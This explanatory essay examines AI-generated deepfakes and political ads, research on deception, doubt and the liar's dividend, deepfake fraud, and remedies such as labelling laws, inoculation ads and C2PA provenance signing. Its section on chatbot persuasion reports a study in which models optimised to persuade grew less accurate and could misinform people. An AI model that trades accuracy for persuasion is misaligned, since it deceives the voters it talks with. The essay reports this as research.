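By the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads. That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which must have been below about $63,000. Of the 2026 ads, 90% came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). An earlier count, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), works out at nearly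 half a million dollars per ad. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no AI disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

These sums measure how hard campaigns tried to reach voters, not whether the ads worked. They cover any ad made with AI, including ads that couldn't deceive anyone.

The election results suggest that AI-generated political ads did not work very well. In Texas, a conservative nonprofit ran AI-generated ads that distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate (Tuquero, 2026, *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*). Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republicans suffered heavy losses across the country, and Javaid (2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*)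 concluded that the ads had not swayed voters. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Election results are a poor measure of advertising's effect, though. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, and Republicans might have lost more seats without the ads. Finding out would take an experiment that showed an ad to some voters but not to other, similar voters. A small effect would be unsurprising, because political advertising of any kind rarely changes many votes. Eady and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook ads or campaign videos shifted vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. A shift that small could decide a very close election but would be impossible to see in most results.

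### Fakes during a war

Breaking news gives fakes a better opportunity than a long campaign does. In the first hours of an attack, many people want footage and little genuine footage is available. Simon and colleagues found no such unmet demand in ordinary times.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-made videos showed Iranian missiles that did not exist and destruction in Israel that had not happened. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most-watched fakes had over 100 million views between them. This shows that fakes can now reach a mass audience before anyone has checked them. But one person can account for several views, and someone who watched a clip may not have believed it. The total also doesn't show how many viewers still believed in the destruction a week later, once journalists had compared the clips with satellite images and reports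 from the ground.

### Dismissing real evidence as fake

A flood of fakes also helps people caught on a genuine recording, because they can claim it is fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he considered it a greater danger than people being fooled by AI content.

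The excuse becomes more plausible as fakes become more common, even to someone who has never fallen for one. But the excuse predates generative AI. Simon and colleagues point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of him from 2005. They think trust in the politician and party loyalty matter more than the available technology in whether such a denial works.

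Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others saw an apology or no response.

Falsely calling a written report fake raised support for the politician across party lines, and raised it more than apologising or staying silent did. It was largely ineffective against video, presumably because people were reluctant to disbelieve what they could see and hear. The false denials did not lower general trust in the media.

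The difference between text and video is reassuring about the period when Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments. They had released their results by 2023, when most people still couldn't make convincing AI video. Video was persuasive evidence partly because it was hard to fake, and it is getting easier to fake. If they repeated the experiments now, the dividend for video might well be closer to the dividend for text.

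### Deception, doubt and trust in news

Hinton's warning that people would not "know what is true anymore" could mean that they would believe false things or that they would no longer know what to believe. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick distinguished between the two in an experiment published in 2020. They showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Some participants saw only the deceptive part, while others saw the whole clip, which reveals that an actor is speaking the words.

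The deceptive versions left more people unsure whether Obama had said it, but did not make people more likely to believe that he had. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The early evidence therefore suggested that doubt was a greater danger than false belief.

Newer research makes deception look more serious than it did in 2020. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media and scored at least as high on credibility (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*). Genuine clips may themselves persuade few people, but the finding means that a campaign could gain as much from an invented speech as from a real one.

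Doubt does not reliably protect people from being misled. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting its specific claims afterwards reduced that influence, so participants could still learn what was true when someone told them.

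Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that an ad's emotional impact can persist even when voters recognise it as synthetic.

Trust in news has held steady internationally in recent years, which suggests that doubt is not spreading to everything. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, found that 40% trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years, when AI images and cloned voices were already spreading. It also found that 58% were worried about telling true from false in online news. In the United States, Gallup found in September 2025 that only 28% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, the lowest figure it had recorded. American trust had been declining for decades before generative AI, so it is difficult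 to say how much AI contributed.

Neither survey supports a sudden, worldwide loss of trust in the first two years after Hinton's warning. They might miss a narrower change, because people could reasonably stop trusting clips from strangers while still trusting their newspaper. NPR (2024) quoted a bleaker view of that year's elections, that AI had polluted the information environment until people "just started to give up". By September 2026, distrust of AI itself, at least, was widespread. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that it was the one thing the American right and left seemed to agree on.

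### Persuasion by chatbot

Text can change people's minds without a faked recording. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The researchers measured changes in opinion by asking participants for their views before and after the conversations.

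Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual mattered less, much as Simon and colleagues had expected. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated about four-fifths of them accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who rewards a chatbot only for changing minds may therefore get one that misinforms people, even if the developer never told it to lie.

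These are some of the strongest measured effects of AI on political opinion, but they come from people recruited by researchers to talk with a chatbot. Few people have such conversations before an election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that people who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of an election, and seldom ask whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots' answers about voting times, places, methods and eligibility were mostly accurate, about 92% to 95% of the time, but less accurate in Spanish. On these practical questions a chatbot will usually leave a voter better informed, though a wrong election date can make someone miss the vote.

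### Fraud

A single convincing fake does the most obvious damage in fraud, because the criminal has to fool only one person, and only until the money is sent. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan found four financial scams among their 78 cases and set them aside as a separate problem, noting that better video could make scams more convincing. The argument that demand limits misinformation does not apply to such scams, since the victims aren't looking for false instructions, and limited attention offers little protection because people pay attention to a call from their boss.

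## What remedies did Hinton propose, and do they work?

Between May 2023 and October 2024, Hinton suggested punishing people who don't label fakes, teaching the public to expect fakes, and giving viewers a way to verify genuine material. He moved on to the later ideas partly because he came to doubt the first.

### Treating fakes like counterfeit money

Hinton told PBS that governments could have rules for fake videos, voices and images very similar to those for counterfeit money, which is a serious crime to print or knowingly pass on. He suggested ten years in prison for anyone who makes a video with AI and doesn't label it. He saw strong regulation as the only way to avoid being swamped by fakes. He had described the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders the week before, and Sanders liked it.

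A month later he was less sure. *Six Areas of Concern from the ‘Godfather of AI’* (Hall, 2023) quotes him saying that it is "very hard" to "mark everything that's fake as fake", and that he didn't know whether anyone could do it.

The comparison with counterfeit money fails in several ways. A currency has one issuer, which publishes its security features, so a shopkeeper can check a suspect note against a known design. Videos have countless makers, and an invented speech has no original to compare it with. Forged notes also have no everyday innocent use, whereas people routinely use AI to clean up a recording or remove red-eye from a photo. A law that punishes faking with ten years in prison therefore has to define exactly how it differs from retouching.

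A label also describes how a video was made, not whether it is true. Old war footage with a false caption would need no label under Hinton's rule, but an honest AI reconstruction of a battle would.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Hinton wanted, though it doesn't include the prison term. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark in the images, audio, video and text their systems produce, and to offer a way to detect it. Organisations and professionals who use those systems to make deepfakes must add a label that people can see or hear.

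Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the hidden marks. That deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge the results. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

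The European Commission (2026) devotes many pages of its final guidelines to the line between retouching and faking. Minor cropping, noise removal and colour correction need no mark, but replacing a face does. An AI video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech is a deepfake whether or not its maker meant to deceive. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because it has no potential to mislead. Obvious satire still needs a disclosure, but one that doesn't spoil the joke.

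The exemption most important to Hinton's warning is for private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media does not have to label it. A platform that only hosts the clip does not have to label it either, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The company behind the AI tool must still mark the file, so viewers may depend on a hidden mark surviving and on somebody checking for it.

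Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels in which to hide a signal. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports that Anthropic and several other companies will watermark their models' writing. The watermark slightly influences which words the model picks, so a detector can estimate how likely it is that the model was involved. Watermarking lowers the quality of very short passages, so the experts who drafted the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling set a threshold of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), which is longer than many social media posts.

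China puts more of the burden on platforms. Since September 2025, its rules have required visible labels on AI-made content that might confuse the public, as well as hidden metadata (information stored inside the file). Platforms must check for that metadata and tell viewers when they find it.

The United States has no general federal labelling law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 carries prison terms for publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, even if they are labelled. Hinton's proposal would instead punish the failure to label.

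California has the most ambitious state law. Since August 2026, it has required companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)). The law does not cover text. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation (AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025)). A bill pending in August would remove the one-million threshold and the optional visible label (TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*).

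State laws on political deepfakes have faced free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Montana required disclosures on deepfake campaign material, and a political action committee accused of breaking the law went to court. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters restricted enforcement, which could mean voters would see more AI in campaign ads in the following weeks (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). She found that the restrictions likely violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). A federal judge had struck down a California law on election deepfakes in 2025, also on free-speech grounds. Elon Musk's company X is challenging Minnesota's law, although the state argues that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks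 Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes sexualised images of people, has fared better. A federal judge refused to block it and found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). American courts seem more willing to accept a law against a specific injury than one that regulates political speech. If even a disclosure rule is struggling in court, judges are very unlikely to uphold a ten-year sentence for an unlabelled political video.

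### Do the labels reach viewers?

In 2025 tests, platforms mostly failed to label AI-made content. The technology publication Indicator put 516 AI-made test posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video that carried a record of its AI origin to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it wasn't real. Both tests came before the European and Californian duties began, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging those laws.

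Labelling 30% of AI content doesn't help a viewer much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are AI-made and platforms label 30 of them. Of the 970 clips without a label, 70 are still AI-made, so the share of fakes among them only falls from 10% to about 7%. The unlabelled fakes are also likely to include the worst ones, because people who intend to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label.

Platforms and creators may have a commercial reason to keep labels discreet. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated.

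Labels can help people tell fakes from real items, but a fake may still influence viewers who notice and believe the label. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

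### Showing people a fake and then revealing it

Hinton proposed his second remedy at a meeting with billionaire philanthropists who wanted to know how they could help. He suggested they pay for a lot of advertisements, each containing a very convincing fake video of a politician such as Trump or Biden. The advertisement would reveal only at the end that the video was fake and that the politician had never said anything like it. Web Summit quotes him comparing this to inoculation, in which people are exposed to a weakened version of a threat and "build up resistance".

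The full version of Vaccari and Chadwick's Obama clip, which reveals the actor, resembles the advertisement Hinton described. But their experiment tested only whether people understood that clip, not whether watching it prepared them for later deepfakes.

There is better evidence that paid advertisements can teach people to recognise manipulation. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos as YouTube advertisements and asked viewers a test question within a day. People who had seen an advertisement were about 5% better at recognising the manipulation technique it explained. The gain is small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people. The videos covered tricks of argument, such as false choices and emotional language, so the result may not apply to deepfakes, where viewers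 have to judge a picture or a voice.

The effect also wears off. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people over time in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), and found that text and video inoculations could remain effective for a month and that reminders helped the effect last longer. A philanthropist who paid for Hinton's advertisements in June would probably have to run them again before a November election.

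The bigger risk is that people stop believing real videos. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two survey experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). The warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulated videos, but did make them more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real. Where fakes are rare, such warnings would cause more mistakes than they prevent.

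Hinton's advertisement could easily have the same effect, because it shows viewers that a fake can fool them but doesn't teach them how to spot the next one. The Australian training in six telltale facial features raised accuracy, so an advertisement that taught viewers what to check might do better. Advice to look for a second source would stay useful longer than advice about faces, which new generators can make obsolete.

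Correcting a specific falsehood afterwards may work better than giving a general warning beforehand, as it did in the experiments with a misleading AI-written article.

In *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Gillmor and Stanley (2024) expect people to become more resistant even without a campaign. They argue that voters may well fall for a cloned president's voice the first time but will adjust after that. They would rather see money go to public education and media literacy than to technical fixes, a position close to Hinton's.

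The plan could also backfire, because anyone could cut off the last few seconds and circulate the rest as real. The advertisement would probably be illegal in the EU as well, because deepfakes there must be labelled by the time viewers first see them, and this one would be revealed as fake only at the end.

### Proving that a video is real

By October 2024 Hinton had turned the problem around. He told a lecture audience in Toronto that he had once believed labelling AI-made material might work, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM. He now found it more plausible to verify that things are real, and thought this would be especially useful for political video advertisements. The check would work like this:

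1. A campaign posts its video on its own website.
2. It puts a QR code in every copy, leading to that page.
3. A viewer who comes across a copy scans the code and confirms that the website really belongs to the campaign.
4. The viewer compares the two videos. If they are identical, the campaign published the one on the viewer's screen.

This avoids the main weakness of labelling, which is that it relies on dishonest people to mark their own fakes. Here the honest publisher marks the real video, and has a reason to do so. A faker can copy the code, but the page it leads to will show a different video. A faker can also build a lookalike website with its own code, so the method depends on the third step. Hinton acknowledged this, saying "all you have to do is know that that website is real".

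The check proves who published a video but doesn't prove that its contents are true. The group that distorted James Talarico's words in AI-generated advertisements could have hosted them on its own website, and every copy would have passed. The method also covers only material that somebody is willing to claim. Michal Šimečka could not have posted the genuine version of a conversation that never happened, and a politician caught on a real recording would be unlikely to host it. A missing code therefore doesn't indicate whether leaked recordings or bystanders' footage are real.

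### Signed records

C2PA, a free standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, extends the idea to ordinary photos and recordings. Along with each file, it stores provenance, a checkable record of where the media came from and how it was edited.

The security comes from digital signatures. A camera's maker puts a secret key in the device and publishes a matching verification key. When someone takes a photo, the camera computes a short fingerprint of the file, h, and uses the secret key to produce a signature:

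s = Sign(secret key, h)

Anyone can later compute the fingerprint again and run

Verify(public key, h, s)

The check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. Gillmor and Stanley give the example of a bystander who films a police officer using force. The camera signs the video. The bystander then uses editing software to cut a part that would identify her, and the software adds a record of the cut and signs the new file. A viewer can confirm that the video came from that make of camera and that the listed edit is the only change.

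The signature shows which key signed the file, but not what was in front of the lens. A forger could play a fake video on a high-resolution monitor and film it with a signing camera, which would produce a valid record of a scene that never took place. Gillmor and Stanley also warn that attackers could extract secret keys, feed a camera a false location or trick editing software into signing things it shouldn't. In 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

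A more common problem is that the record is lost. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a platform may remove it during upload. A genuine photo that has lost its record is indistinguishable from one that never had any, and an AI image that has lost its record no longer carries evidence of its origin.

### The ACLU against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress, considers deepfakes "a solvable problem". In *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a 'solvable problem'*, Smith (2025) reports that Bores draws a comparison with HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. In the 1990s sceptics doubted that people would ever trust online financial transactions, but customers are now suspicious of a banking site without a secure connection. Bores wants devices and software to attach C2PA records by default,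 so that people can be sceptical of any image without one.

Gillmor and Stanley think that habit would be harmful. Viewers and editors would come to trust only files signed by products from large companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. If someone in a poor neighbourhood filmed police abuse on an old phone, people might dismiss the video because it had no signature. Editing the footage on a company's cloud service could also expose it to the police before its owner was ready to release it.

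Who is right depends largely on how many genuine items carry a record. A hypothetical feed of 1,000 items contains 50 fakes, none with a valid record. If 10% of the 950 real items have a record, 855 real items and 50 fakes do not, so only about 6% of the items without a record are fake. Bores's rule would be nearly useless. If 90% of the real items have a record, 95 real items and 50 fakes do not, so about a third of the items without a record are fake. Scepticism is then reasonable, but about two-thirds of those items are still genuine, and many of them would come from the people the ACLU is worried about.

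Bores's comparison is also limited because HTTPS confirms that a customer has reached the website named in the address bar, not that the company behind it is honest. It works well for banks because customers already know which bank they use. A viewer who sees a signed clip from an unknown account knows where it came from but still has to decide whether to trust that source. Gillmor and Stanley conclude that people will keep judging media as they always have, by asking who posted it, whether that person has a reason to lie and whether anybody disputes it.

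The two positions are compatible if people count a valid record in an item's favour but draw no conclusion from a missing one. Bores would then lose much of what he wants, at least until signing is nearly universal.

Signing is spreading but is still far from universal. Google's Pixel 10, released in August 2025, attaches C2PA records to photos from its camera app by default, and OpenAI attaches them to Sora videos. The EU's rules allow companies to use such records to mark AI output but do not require a full history of each file. California goes further by requiring large online platforms to detect and disclose provenance data from January 2027, which should address the failure that the Washington Post found. According to AGORA's summary of the law, makers of cameras and other recording devices must embed a hidden disclosure by default from January 2028, which is close to the default Bores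 asked for. People will keep their older phones for years after that, so unsigned footage will remain common.
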